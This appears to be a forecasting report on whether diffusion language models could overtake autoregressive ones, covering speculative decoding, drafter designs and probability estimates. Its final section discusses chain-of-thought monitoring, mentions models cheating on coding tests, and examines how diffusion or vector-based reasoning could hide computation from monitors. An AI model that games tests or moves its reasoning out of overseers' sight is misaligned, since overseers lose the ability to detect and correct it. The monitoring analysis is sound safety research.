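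Sudoku shows the attraction of diffusion models more clearly. The player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that each row, column and 3 × 3 box contains every digit once. The player may have to work out cells further down before the first empty one. A model that writes the grid row by row, with no working beforehand, then has to guess. A diffusion model can start with the cells that have only one possible digit, wherever they are, and use them to work out the rest. The grid also fits inside one canvas, so the model can revise any cell until the end.

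As released, DiffusionGemma solved none of the Sudoku puzzles. After Google DeepMind fine-tuned a small set of added weights on examples, the model solved 84.4% of the puzzles, and the average number of passes fell from 40.65 to 10.72. When all the weights were fine-tuned, it solved more than 85% of 4,096 puzzles it hadn't seen.

DiffusionGemma could already fill cells in any order before fine-tuning, but it scored 0%. To reach 84%, it had to learn which cells to settle first. The experiment compares DiffusionGemma only with itself before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well a fine-tuned Gemma 4 would do, either writing the grid directly or reasoning about it first. Sudoku also suits diffusion unusually well, because the answer is short and has a fixed length, and the rules link distant cells. Most work that customers pay for, such as a long coding task, doesn't have that form.

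### Whether the gap can close

Proponents argue that diffusion models are weaker mainly because they are new and small. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* presents Mercury 3 as proof that the method scales. The model has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1 and scores about three times as high as the small version of Mercury 1 across standard benchmarks. Inception concludes that the scaling laws behind autoregressive progress "hold for diffusion too".

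Mercury 3 shows that a large diffusion model can work, which was uncertain when LLaDA appeared. It is weaker evidence about scaling laws, which relate performance to size or compute with other things held equal, because Inception also had about 20 months to improve its data and methods. A threefold gain also doesn't show whether diffusion is catching up, because autoregressive models improved too. The successive comparisons with Haiku suggest that the two kinds of model have advanced at about the same rate.

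Some customers report better results than the comparison with small models would suggest. TinyFish, which builds web agents, ran Mercury 3 on 50 live navigation tasks. Mercury 3 completed half of them, significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 on the October index. If that held across many kinds of agent work, Mercury 3 would be much closer to the frontier than the comparison with small models suggests. But with 50 tasks, the standard error on a score of 50% is about 7 points, and Inception doesn't give GPT-6.1 Sol's score. The test also used TinyFish's own software, and on this kind of work a fast model has time to try more approaches.

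*How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) treats iterative refinement with built-in error correction as a basic part of a practical diffusion model. If correction works as hoped, larger models should gain from it, because they are better at recognising mistakes. DiffusionGemma corrected itself in the arithmetic example, but in rare cases it still gets stuck repeating a common word such as "the", as the parallel translation models of 2017 also did. Google DeepMind attributes the repetition to the small number of passes.

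Sceptics can argue that diffusion models show better quality when autoregressive models are handicapped by having to answer first, without thinking or drafting. In the table of converted scores, where both kinds of model could reason at length, the autoregressive version was ahead on every test. Supporters can fairly answer that nobody has published a comparison in which the diffusion model had an equal budget and no speed target. Google DeepMind itself attributes the gap partly to the borrowed weights, the short fine-tuning and design choices inherited from Gemma 4. Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence can't show whether the disadvantage is permanent or due to a lack of investment.

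For outcome B, even a modest loss would matter, because the leading models are close together. When version 5 of the index came out in October, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, GPT-6 Astra second with 57, GPT-6.1 Sol third with 55 and Gemini 4 Argon sixth with 50. A developer that converted the top model could have lost at most 3 points and still reached the top three, and a loss of 8 would have put it level with sixth place. Index points aren't equivalent to the benchmark points in the Gemma comparison, but the index weights agent tasks heavily, and DiffusionGemma lost an average of 12 points on the three Tau2 agent tests.

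## Mixed designs and faster autoregressive models

A developer that converts its best model to diffusion gains speed but, so far, loses quality. Speculative decoding gains speed and keeps the quality, because the original autoregressive model checks every drafted token. The drafter can be a diffusion model, and such drafters have made autoregressive models roughly two to five times as fast for a single user. If frontier developers settle for this, diffusion will become a component of autoregressive systems (outcome A) rather than replace them.

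### How speculative decoding keeps the output unchanged

Checking a draft is cheap because an autoregressive transformer can score existing text in a single pass, as it does in training. Each cycle of speculative decoding works as follows:

1. The drafter proposes several tokens, drawing each from its own distribution $q$.
2. The main model reads the whole draft in one pass, which gives its distribution $p$ at every position.
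3. Going from left to right, the server accepts a drafted token $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$.
4. At the first rejection it discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the positive part of $p - q$, rescaled to add up to 1.
5. If it accepts the whole draft, the main model's pass also supplies one extra token.

Suppose the text so far is "The ferry leaves" and three words could follow:

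| | port | early | late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, $p$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Drafter, $q$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Added after a rejection | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The drafter proposes "port" too often, so the server rejects a quarter of those proposals and writes "early" instead. The total matches the main model exactly, and it does so for any pair of distributions:

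$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(p(x) - q(x), 0) = p(x).$$

The first term is the chance that the server accepts $x$ from the draft, and the second is the chance that $x$ replaces a rejected token. A bad drafter wastes time by causing more rejections, but it can't change the probabilities of the finished text. If the main model always takes its most likely token, the text is identical to what it would produce without a drafter, as *DynaDFlash* (2026) notes.

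The guarantee holds only if the software applies the rule correctly. In *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a rival method, I-DLM, whose theory promised exact output. Its published code always drafted the most likely token but checked it as if it had been drawn at random. It averaged 75.6% over twelve tests, compared with 76.6% for the original model, a gap small enough to miss easily. With a corrected sampler, I-DLM's published weights scored 76.5%.

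### Why longer drafts stop helping

The best speculative methods reach their 3 to 6 tokens per pass with drafts of typically 8 tokens, according to Google DeepMind. Longer drafts add little, because a drafted token is useful only if the main model has accepted every token before it. If each token has the same chance $a$ of acceptance, a draft of $\gamma$ tokens yields on average

$$\frac{1 - a^{\gamma+1}}{1 - a}$$

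tokens per cycle, including the one that the main model adds. At $a = 0.8$, a draft of 8 tokens yields 4.3 and a draft of 16 yields 4.9. No draft, however long, would yield more than 5.

In practice $a$ also falls with distance. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) says that a small drafter has limited capacity and becomes unreliable beyond a short horizon. If it writes one token at a time, it also builds on its own mistakes. Drafting suits diffusion unusually well because the clashes that can arise from filling all positions at once, such as "red moon", only waste time in a draft. The main model will probably reject "moon".

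The two main autoregressive approaches are EAGLE-3, which adds a separate one-layer drafter, and multi-token prediction, which builds drafting into the main model. In Fu and colleagues' tests with 31-token drafts, EAGLE-3 averaged 2.75 tokens per cycle and multi-token prediction averaged 4.24, but the two were tested on different main models.

### Diffusion models as drafters

Chen, Liang and Liu (2026), in *DFlash*, express the time per finished token as

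$$L = \frac{T_{\text{draft}} + T_{\text{verify}}}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of tokens per cycle. An autoregressive drafter's $T_{\text{draft}}$ grows with every token it proposes, so designers have to keep it tiny. DFlash fills 15 blanks in a single pass, so it can afford five layers. It also takes internal features from five layers of the main model and feeds them into the keys and values of each of its own layers. Without those features, the speedup was only two- to threefold.

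With them, DFlash made Qwen3 models 4.9 times as fast on average when thinking was off and the models always took the most likely token. With thinking on and random sampling, Qwen3-8B ran 3.7 to 4.0 times as fast. On a B200, a newer NVIDIA chip, the speedup on mathematics problems fell from 5.1 times with one request to 2.8 times with 32. DiffusionGemma lost its advantage over Gemma 4 at about that load, although on an older chip. Drafting can even slow a model down when the server is busy. With 32 requests, EAGLE-3 with 60 drafted tokens cut LLaMA 3.1 8B to 0.6 times its normal speed, while DFlash ran it at 1.6 times.

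DFlash also produces fewer tokens per cycle on long inputs, which matters for agents. On one set of questions about documents, the number fell from 4.91 with 1,000 tokens of context to 3.61 with 16,000. Chen and colleagues raised the 16,000-token result to 6.05 by fine-tuning the drafter on only 1,600 long examples.

Faster drafting can't add much more speed. *DScale* (2026) measured DFlash with 16 simultaneous requests and found that checking took 83.3% of the GPU's computing time and drafting 10.9%. Further gains have to come from faster checks or from more accepted tokens per check. *Accelerating Speculative Decoding with Block Diffusion Draft Trees* (2026) aims to get more tokens accepted by checking a tree of plausible continuations from one diffusion pass, whereas DFlash checks a single continuation. Checking a tree takes more computation, so the method suits a chip serving few users.

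### Uno

Sahoo and colleagues put the drafter inside the main model. Their design, Uno, starts from a finished autoregressive model with frozen weights and adds a light set of diffusion weights to every layer. For each weight matrix, the drafting network uses

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + 2\,UD,$$

where $U$ and $D$ are thin matrices with an inner dimension of 128. Only $U$ and $D$ are trainable. For the team's own 8-billion-parameter model, this took 7 billion tokens and about 60 hours on 64 H200 chips, after roughly 24 trillion tokens of autoregressive training.

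To generate text, the server appends a few random tokens to the existing text. One pass turns them into a draft, with the added weights active only at the random positions. The first new token comes from the original weights alone, so it needs no check. A second pass checks the rest using only the original weights. Each cycle takes two passes and yields at least two tokens, so Uno never needs more passes than ordinary generation. Drafting and checking also share one KV cache, which saves memory.

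The abstract promises speedups of up to 3 times, "including at the largest batch size". The paper's conclusion lowers this to 2 times for the largest batch, and its measurements are lower still:

| Tokens per second on one H200 | One request | Largest batch |
|---|---|---|
| The 8B model, autoregressive | 176 | 3,577 |
| The same model with Uno | 383 | 5,255 |
| DiffusionGemma | 836 | 1,136 |

Uno's speed gain is 2.2-fold for one user and 1.5-fold at full load. When the team added diffusion weights to Qwen3-8B, the gains were 2.5-fold and 1.6-fold. DiffusionGemma is about twice as fast as Uno for a single user, but a full server produces 4.6 times as much text with Uno as with DiffusionGemma.

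The quality comparison is more lopsided:

| Test | Uno (8B) | Mercury 2 | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2 Telecom (tool use) | 90.1 | 71 | 68.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 39.6 | 27 | 14.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 68.4 | not tested | 18.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 68.0 | 36 | 19.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 77.1 | 77 | 70.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 14.3 | 20 | 17.7 |

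Because Uno's output follows the autoregressive model's distribution, these are the scores of an autoregressive model, and the diffusion weights don't affect them. The model's developers also trained it heavily on agent tasks, so the table can't show how much of DiffusionGemma's deficit comes from diffusion. It does show that for a buyer choosing in September 2026, a small autoregressive model with fast drafting was a much better option for agent work.

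Uno's lead over other drafters is less secure. In Sahoo and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, Uno produced 445 tokens per second for one user and DFlash produced 370. But they ran DFlash in thinking mode with a published drafter whose developers recommend turning thinking off. On three tests that both teams used, Sahoo and colleagues measured an average of 2.8 tokens per cycle for DFlash, while Chen and colleagues measured 4.8 with drafters trained on reasoning. If speed rose in proportion, DFlash would reach about 640 tokens per second and beat Uno. Even as tested, Uno led by only 7% at the largest batch.

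Uno also speeds up reinforcement learning. Sahoo and colleagues trained the diffusion weights once, then updated only the autoregressive weights during reinforcement learning and kept using the original diffusion drafter for trial answers. Tokens per pass fell by only 6%, and training ran up to 40% faster. Mathematics and code gained most. Search and tool-use training gained less because most of its time was spent waiting for tools.

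Nobody has yet shown these gains on a very large model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the institute that developed Uno, includes diffusion weights for the models with 0.9 and 7 billion parameters but not for the 375-billion-parameter flagship. The smallest model became only 1.2 times as fast. Larger models may gain more, since Fu and colleagues found that their models' drafts generally improved as size increased from 3 to 14 billion parameters.

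### Models that can switch modes

Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, a family of NVIDIA models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learns both kinds of generation with the same weights. After a purely autoregressive stage, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}},$$

the next-token loss plus a weighted block-diffusion loss. The model can then write one token at a time, denoise blocks, or draft by diffusion and check the draft autoregressively. Fu and colleagues recommend the autoregressive mode for busy servers and self-checked drafting for quiet ones.

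On ten tests with thinking turned off, the 8B model averaged 63.6% in autoregressive mode, 63.2% in diffusion mode and 62.8% with self-checked drafting. Diffusion lowers its quality far less than DiffusionGemma's, probably in part because it finishes 2.6 tokens per pass instead of 20. Adding the diffusion loss to training didn't lower the average autoregressive score, although the model followed detailed instructions slightly less well.

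Self-checked drafting produces 6.82 tokens per cycle on a broad set of prompts, but each cycle takes two full passes, so the rate is 3.41 tokens per pass. Fu and colleagues estimate that diffusion without any check could reach 6.02 tokens per pass with an ideal sampler. This is the best argument that drafting won't provide all of diffusion's benefits. Checking takes a second pass and discards correct tokens that come after the first mistake. But the ideal sampler relies on advance information about which tokens the model will end up choosing. The usual practical sampler, which keeps tokens predicted with high confidence, reaches about 3 tokens per pass at comparable accuracy, and a trained version improved on that by a factor of 1.3.

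"Lossless" can also mean two things for these models. Uno reproduces the distribution of a model that already existed, while Nemotron's checked drafts reproduce that of its own autoregressive mode, which has retrained weights and therefore differs from the model NVIDIA started with. DiffusionGemma's autoregressive mode differs from the original Gemma 4 for the same reason. Google DeepMind suggests sending each request to one mode or the other according to its difficulty and urgency, but a company that wanted the best answers to hard requests would have to keep the original Gemma 4 as well.

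### Faster chips

On NVIDIA's newest chips, autoregressive models with diffusion drafters already match the speeds that made diffusion models stand out. On a B200, Qwen3-8B generated 1,175 tokens per second on mathematics problems with DFlash, compared with 230 without it. Nemotron's 8B model reached 1,015 on a GB200 with self-checked drafting. Among diffusion models, Mercury 2.5 runs at 1,107 tokens per second, and DiffusionGemma averaged 1,456 on the older H100. DiffusionGemma would presumably be faster on a B200, so these figures don't show that autoregressive models have caught up on equal hardware.

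Specialised chips could narrow the gap further. Cerebras and Groq build chips that keep a model's weights in on-chip memory, where the arithmetic units can read them much faster. By the roofline rule, an H100 can process about 300 token positions at once before it runs out of idle arithmetic capacity. A chip with the same arithmetic capacity and 30 times the memory bandwidth would run out at about 10, fewer than the 32 in one user's block. Ordinary autoregressive generation could be up to 30 times as fast on such a chip, and diffusion and drafting would have little spare computation to use. However, on-chip memory is small, so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

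### From the same distribution to a different one

The designs form a line, from those that leave the original model's distribution alone to those that replace it:

| Design | Distribution of the finished text | Outcome if the model ranks high enough |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-3, multi-token prediction | the original model's | none |
| DFlash, Uno | the original model's | A |
| Nemotron, drafting and checking itself | its own autoregressive mode's | A |
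| DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | its own autoregressive mode's | none |
| DiffusionGemma or Nemotron, diffusion mode | a new one, block by block | B |
| iLLaDA, with answers of 2,000 tokens or more | a new one, over the whole answer | C |

Uno is a borderline case for A. It takes a single denoising step, and each position in its draft attends only to earlier ones, which makes it more like multi-token prediction than like DiffusionGemma. It still counts because its drafting weights are trained to restore text from random tokens.

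For a frontier developer, A is a much easier step than B. A preserves the model's scores, and in principle its safety evaluations still apply, while B has so far lowered scores by several points. If the weights are open, others can do A without the developer's help, as Sahoo and colleagues did when they built their Qwen3 version without access to Qwen's training data.

A could still lead to B. Uno's drafting weights can take many denoising steps instead of one, and Sahoo and colleagues say the unchecked text might then become better than the autoregressive model's. If so, the check would lower quality, and a developer would have a reason to switch it off. They leave that experiment to future work.

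## Putting a probability on it

A block-diffusion model has about a 4% chance of reaching the top three (outcome B) by the end of 2028, and about 8% by the end of 2030. Diffusion is much more likely to enter leading systems as a drafting aid for autoregressive models (outcome A). These figures are the author's judgement, as is every probability below that isn't credited to a named forecaster.

| Outcome (author's estimates) | Confirmed by end of 2028 | Confirmed by end of 2030 | Happens by end of 2030, confirmed or not |
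|---|---|---|---|
| A. Diffusion as an accelerator | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| B. Block diffusion at the frontier | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| C. Whole answers at once | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| D. A different network | 1% | 3% | 4% |

"Confirmed" means the developer states the method or outsiders can check it, as the tests require. The decimals for C are there only to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

### Four conditions for block diffusion

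For outcome B to happen, a leading developer has to build a block-diffusion model at frontier scale, either from scratch or by conversion. The model's quality has to be close enough to that of the leading models that its speed can make up the difference, for instance by allowing more reasoning in the same time. It also has to be cheaper to run on busy servers. And the developer must not already be getting most of the speedup from speculative decoding, which doesn't reduce quality.

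Each cell below gives a low, a central and a high estimate, and each estimate assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition for B (author's estimates) | Evidence | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer builds one at frontier scale | Converting Gemma 4 took under a tenth of its training tokens, but no leading developer has announced a frontier-scale version | 15 / 35 / 60% | 30 / 55 / 80% |
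| The quality gap closes to within what speed can buy | DiffusionGemma scores about 8 points below Gemma 4 | 10 / 25 / 50% | 15 / 40 / 65% |
| Serving costs favour it under real load | Small blocks doubled the traffic a server could take, though against a rival without speculative decoding | 30 / 50 / 70% | 35 / 55 / 75% |
| Mixed designs don't capture the gain first | Uno already adds speed on a full server at no cost in quality | 20 / 40 / 60% | 20 / 40 / 60% |
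| **Product** | | **0.09 / 1.8 / 12.6%** | **0.3 / 4.8 / 23.4%** |

The central product for 2028 is 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.0175.

The first condition depends on the largest companies, because the specialists have much less money. Ermon announced in *The Next Step for dLLMs* that Inception had raised $50 million. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 17 million hours on H100s, or roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs if the chips ran at 40% of their peak rate. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on a single pass over 10 trillion tokens takes more than that. In September, Ermon described Mercury 2.5 as the largest diffusion language model ever trained, to the company's knowledge. It scored 12 on an index where the leaders scored 53, so the leading developers had apparently not yet released a serious attempt.

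A fast model may be able to recover some quality by reasoning for longer. Mercury 2.5 generated 35 million tokens while taking the index's tests, compared with a median of 85 million for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis, so it could reason more than twice as long before reaching that median. But longer reasoning helps only if the model uses it well, and DiffusionGemma gained little from extra passes after its final training.

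Research could also narrow the gap. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively* cut continuous diffusion's compute multiple from 64 to 20, mainly by giving a 2023 model a modern network design. That is a large gain from ordinary engineering, but a multiple of 20 is still far too high for a frontier model trained from scratch.

### Whole answers at once

Outcome C has the same four conditions, but each is harder to meet.

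| Condition for C (author's estimates) | Evidence | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer builds one at frontier scale | iLLaDA, a recent fully bidirectional model, has only 8 billion parameters | 3 / 8 / 20% | 5 / 15 / 35% |
| The quality gap closes to within what speed can buy | Full-sequence models needed 12.8 times the training compute | 4 / 12 / 30% | 6 / 20 / 45% |
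| Serving costs favour it under real load | One 2,000-token stretch needs almost seven times an H100's idle capacity | 8 / 20 / 40% | 10 / 25 / 50% |
| Mixed designs don't capture the gain first | Block diffusion is a further rival here, alongside drafting | 15 / 35 / 60% | 15 / 35 / 60% |
| **Product** | | **0.001 / 0.07 / 1.4%** | **0.005 / 0.26 / 4.7%** |

Developers have also been moving away from C. *Continuous Diffusion Rivals Discrete in Language Modeling* reports that diffusion models have come closer to autoregressive quality as they have become more like autoregressive models, and that developers in industry are scaling up models with causal attention and blocks of 4 to 32 tokens. The paper presents this trend as unfortunate because such models lose some of the abilities that made diffusion attractive, including generation in very few steps. A developer that wanted those abilities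 badly enough might still pursue C.

### From the products to the estimates

The products of the central estimates are too low, because the conditions tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a sampler that settles many more correct tokens per pass would raise quality at a given speed, cut serving costs and make drafting less attractive. The table's estimates are conditional, which should account for this in principle, but people rarely raise their estimates enough when they assume that earlier conditions have held.

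One way to allow for shared causes is to treat the low, central and high columns as three possible worlds. With a weight of one quarter on the low world, one half on the central and one quarter on the high, B by the end of 2028 comes to

$$0.25 \times 0.09\% + 0.5 \times 1.75\% + 0.25 \times 12.6\% \approx 4.0\%.$$

The same weights give 8.3% for B by 2030, and 0.4% and 1.3% for C. Most of the probability comes from the high world. Giving that world a one-in-ten chance would roughly halve the estimates for B.

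Long chains also push almost any estimate towards zero. Four conditions at 60% each give 13%, while eight give 1.7%, so a forecaster can make an event look very unlikely just by dividing it into more steps. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as a developer selling a diffusion model as a premium fast service even though it costs more to run, or releasing one mainly to win a ranking. Increasing the estimates by a fifth to account for these routes brings B to about 5% and 10%.

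Secrecy lowers the probabilities, because an undisclosed success would count as "no". B would be harder to hide than A, because the text would arrive in blocks and the developer would probably want to advertise the speed. Assuming a one-in-five chance that a success goes undisclosed brings the probabilities of a confirmed success back down to 4% and 8%.

The record of earlier challengers gives a similar range. Laplace's rule put the eventual chance of displacement between 1 in 5 and 1 in 3. If success were equally likely to come in any of the next 15 years, this would imply 3% to 4% within two years and 5% to 9% within four. The 15 years are a guess, and counting differently gives very different answers. Researchers have worked on parallel text generation for nine years without taking it to the top. Applied to years, the same rule gives the chance of success within the next $k$ years as

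$$\frac{k}{9+k+1},$$

or 17% for two years and 29% for four. That is too high, mainly because the rule would have given the method even odds of winning in its very first year. But it is a reason not to go much below the estimates for B.

### Direct estimates for A and D

The easiest way for A to happen is through open weights, because anyone can train a diffusion drafter for a model they can download. In October the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its weights weren't out yet. It scored 46 points, 12 behind the leader and 4 behind sixth place. On the previous version of the index, the best open model was only 3 points behind the leader.

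By the end of 2028, an open-weight model has perhaps a 70% chance of entering the top ten, and in that case there is a 50% chance that someone will publish a diffusion drafter for it. A closed developer might also disclose that it uses one, at perhaps 15%. The chance of at least one of these is

$$1 - (1 - 0.35)(1 - 0.15) \approx 45\%.$$

A reasonable range is 25% to 65%. The main doubt is whether diffusion drafters will stay ahead of multi-token prediction, which developers can build into a model from the start.

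D gets 1% and 3%, because leading open models have kept some attention over stored tokens even as they replaced most of it. But *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that researchers will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. He gave no date, and a successor that kept even one attention layer would fail D's strict test.

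### What others have forecast

The closest published forecast to B is *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027?*, a real-money Polymarket market on diffusion large language models (dLLMs). It pays out if one tops Chatbot Arena at any time before the end of 2026. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. In May 2026 traders put the chance at 5%, although Mercury 2 ranked only about 108th.

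That price looks high next to a 4% estimate for the top three over two years, but people had traded only $2,562. A trader who was sure of "no" could have earned about 5% by locking up money for seven months, so traders had little incentive to correct the price. The rules also count any model whose developer describes diffusion as central to its "text-generation or decoding process". A leading autoregressive model with a diffusion drafter might qualify, which would make the question partly about A.

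Polymarket also ran a market on the first condition in the chain, but only for xAI, the developer of Grok. In May, traders on *Will xAI release a dLLM by June 30?* gave a 6% chance that the company would publicly release a diffusion model of any size by that date.

Traders on Manifold gave much higher odds, 28% in May 2026, to *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*. Under its rules, text diffusion counts if it is the model's main way of generating text, but so does a significant fusion of a transformer with other components. Much of the trading concerned hybrids with state-space layers. One automated trader put the chance at 75% because of Mamba-3, a new state-space design, and another trader told it to recheck the criteria.

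Forecasters have tended to expect change too soon. The same Manifold question stood at 39% in September 2025, though some decline is natural as a deadline approaches. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave transformers only a 72% chance of still leading most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, which now looks too low. An older Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, asked about December 2025. Its 62 forecasters gave transformers an 87% chance and were right to favour them.

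The most optimistic statement with a timeframe for diffusion comes from a journalist, Hiner, who wrote in October that diffusion models "could match traditional frontier LLMs in the next year". To do so, they would have to progress much faster relative to frontier models than Mercury has so far, since each version of Mercury has matched the small models of its own time.

### Reasoning in vectors

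Forecasters have paid more attention to the related question of whether leading models will stop reasoning in words. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (Arike, 2025) gives six arguments for such a change and seven against. It uses "neuralese" to mean reasoning in long chains of internal vectors that people can't read.

The main argument in favour is that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the vectors inside a network contain thousands of numbers. The main obstacle is training. If each position depends on a vector computed at the previous one, the network can no longer process every position of a training text at once. Diffusion largely avoids this problem because the model learns to restore a whole damaged text in one pass.

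Other arguments apply to both. Developers and customers value reasoning they can read, for debugging as well as safety. But Arike doubts that companies would forgo unreadable reasoning for long if it turned out to be much more capable, and a commenter predicted that every company would adopt it once the immediate problems were under control. Safety concerns therefore lower the estimate for B only slightly. If block diffusion produced the best model, competition would probably push companies to adopt it.

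Arike reached no firm view, but was slightly more optimistic about transformers than two prediction markets. One of them, Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, stood at 47%. It concerns the first systems able to speed up AI progress thirtyfold. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* gave a 70% chance of this happening by the end of 2030, down from 86% in November 2025. Thinking in a mixture of text, images and video also counts if people can't follow it.

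None of these percentages is an estimate for B, because an autoregressive model could reason in vectors and a diffusion model could write out its reasoning in plain English. But they suggest that readable reasoning could disappear without any change in the order of generation, which forecasters consider far more likely than a diffusion model taking the lead.

### AI-run research

AI systems now do some of the research that could produce a successor to autoregressive models. Inception used swarms of Mercury 3 agents to improve Mercury 3, and Hiner reports that they raised its speed by 16% beyond what the company's engineers had achieved. Willison (2026), in a post about OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration*, notes that the use of coding agents grew rapidly among the company's researchers in 2026. OpenAI said in the report that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern"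 and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, nine months before the first forecast date.

Such agents could help diffusion by running the many small experiments needed to compare designs, like the 1,700 models that Wang and colleagues trained. They could also make switching to diffusion easier by rewriting the serving software and training code that engineers have spent years building around autoregressive models. Google DeepMind blamed some of DiffusionGemma's weakness in large batches on missing software of this kind.

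Autoregressive developers could also use agents to look for gains like Inception's 16%, which was an improvement to an existing system. The companies with the most agents and chips also have the most invested in autoregressive models. One trader on Manifold gave up a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

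Even if agents doubled the pace of diffusion research and did nothing for autoregressive models, the next two years would bring four years of relative progress, and the probability of B by the end of 2028 would rise from 4% to about 8%. If they helped both equally, which is probably closer to the truth, the gap would close no faster and the estimate would stay at 4%. Developers would also still need large training runs. According to Arike, these rarely last longer than six months, so a developer has time for about four in succession before the end of 2028.

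### Observations that would change the estimates

| Observation, with its deadline | Change in the author's estimate |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2027: an independent test with at least 64 simultaneous requests shows a diffusion model serving more traffic than an equally good autoregressive model with speculative decoding | B by 2030 rises from 8% to 11% |
| 31 December 2027: a developer with a model in the top five releases a diffusion model as large as its main models | B rises from 4% to 14% by 2028, and from 8% to 20% by 2030 |
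| 31 December 2027: no such developer has done so | B falls to 1.5% by 2028 and 5% by 2030 |
| 31 December 2027: someone converts a model of at least 100 billion parameters and loses no more than 2 points on a broad set of tests | B by 2030 rises from 8% to 15% |
| 31 December 2027: no open-weight model has entered the top ten | A falls from 45% to 25% by 2028, and from 60% to 45% by 2030 |
| 30 June 2028: full-sequence diffusion trained on fresh text with at least $10^{23}$ FLOPs needs less than 3 times the compute of an autoregressive model | C by 2030 rises from 1.3% to 4% |
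| 31 December 2028: a model with no attention over stored tokens enters the top ten | D by 2030 rises from 3% to 15% |

If a top-ten model is confirmed to use a diffusion drafter, A resolves as "yes". The probability of B by 2030 would then fall from 8% to 7%, because the developer would already have much of the speed that block diffusion offers.

The changes can't simply be added together, since several of these events would tend to happen at the same time. The average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, should also equal today's estimate; otherwise today's estimate is already wrong. For example, a large diffusion release by the end of 2027 has about a 20% chance. The estimate for B by 2030 would rise to 20% if that happened and fall to 5% if it didn't, so the average is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%, the same as today's.

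## Whether the model's reasoning can still be read

Developers typically have one AI model monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes before acting (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Misbehaviour such as cheating on a coding test often shows only in that written reasoning. A model that uses diffusion only for drafting (outcome A) writes the same reasoning as it would without the drafter. Outcomes B and C would change how the reasoning is produced, because a diffusion model does more computation before it settles on readable text. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, but mostly on long answers, which DiffusionGemma writes block by block from left to right. The newest autoregressive models can also do more reasoning without writing it down.

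### Why long reasoning has to pass through tokens

Within a single pass, an autoregressive transformer can move information to higher layers and later tokens, but not back to lower layers. To send a result from its last layer back to its first, it has to write a token. A calculation too long for one pass, like the number puzzle described earlier, therefore has to put intermediate results into the text. Because the model learned from human writing, its text usually means roughly what a person would take it to mean, so people tend to be able to follow hard reasoning by reading it.

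Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the longest run of sequential computation that a model can do without passing through something a person can read. To calculate it, they treat the whole process of generating an answer as a circuit of simple operations, most of which combine two numbers, and mark certain points as readable. Then

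$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\,\min_{C}\,\ell(C),$$

where $u$ is any readable point, $C$ is any circuit that computes $u$ from the readable points before it, and $\ell(C)$ is the length of the longest path through that circuit. Taking the shallowest circuit means that the result doesn't depend on how a programmer happened to write the network. A limit on circuit size rules out a giant table listing the answer to every possible input. Nobody can search through all the circuits, so the published figures are upper bounds.

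The depth counts operations that have to wait for one another. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, because a circuit can add them in pairs at the same time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies an activation function, which takes 2 rounds.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
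- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. Making the hidden layers 256 times as wide would raise it only to 25, so depth comes mainly from the number of layers. Longer texts also add little. The bound for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 is 11,662 at the maximum context length, and doubling the text adds only 20. But if a model fed an unreadable vector back into itself 1,000 times before writing anything, its opaque depth would be about 1,000 times that of a single pass.

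Whether a model's reasoning can still be read depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether an observer can answer questions about the model's behaviour from a given point in its computation, and whether training directly pushed that point to resemble human text. A diffusion model's intermediate tokens generally pass the second check, because training compares the prediction from a single denoising step with real text.

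Even readable tokens may not explain the reasoning. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why. An autoregressive chain of thought usually includes the reason, because it imitates how people write out an argument.

### The vectors between denoising steps

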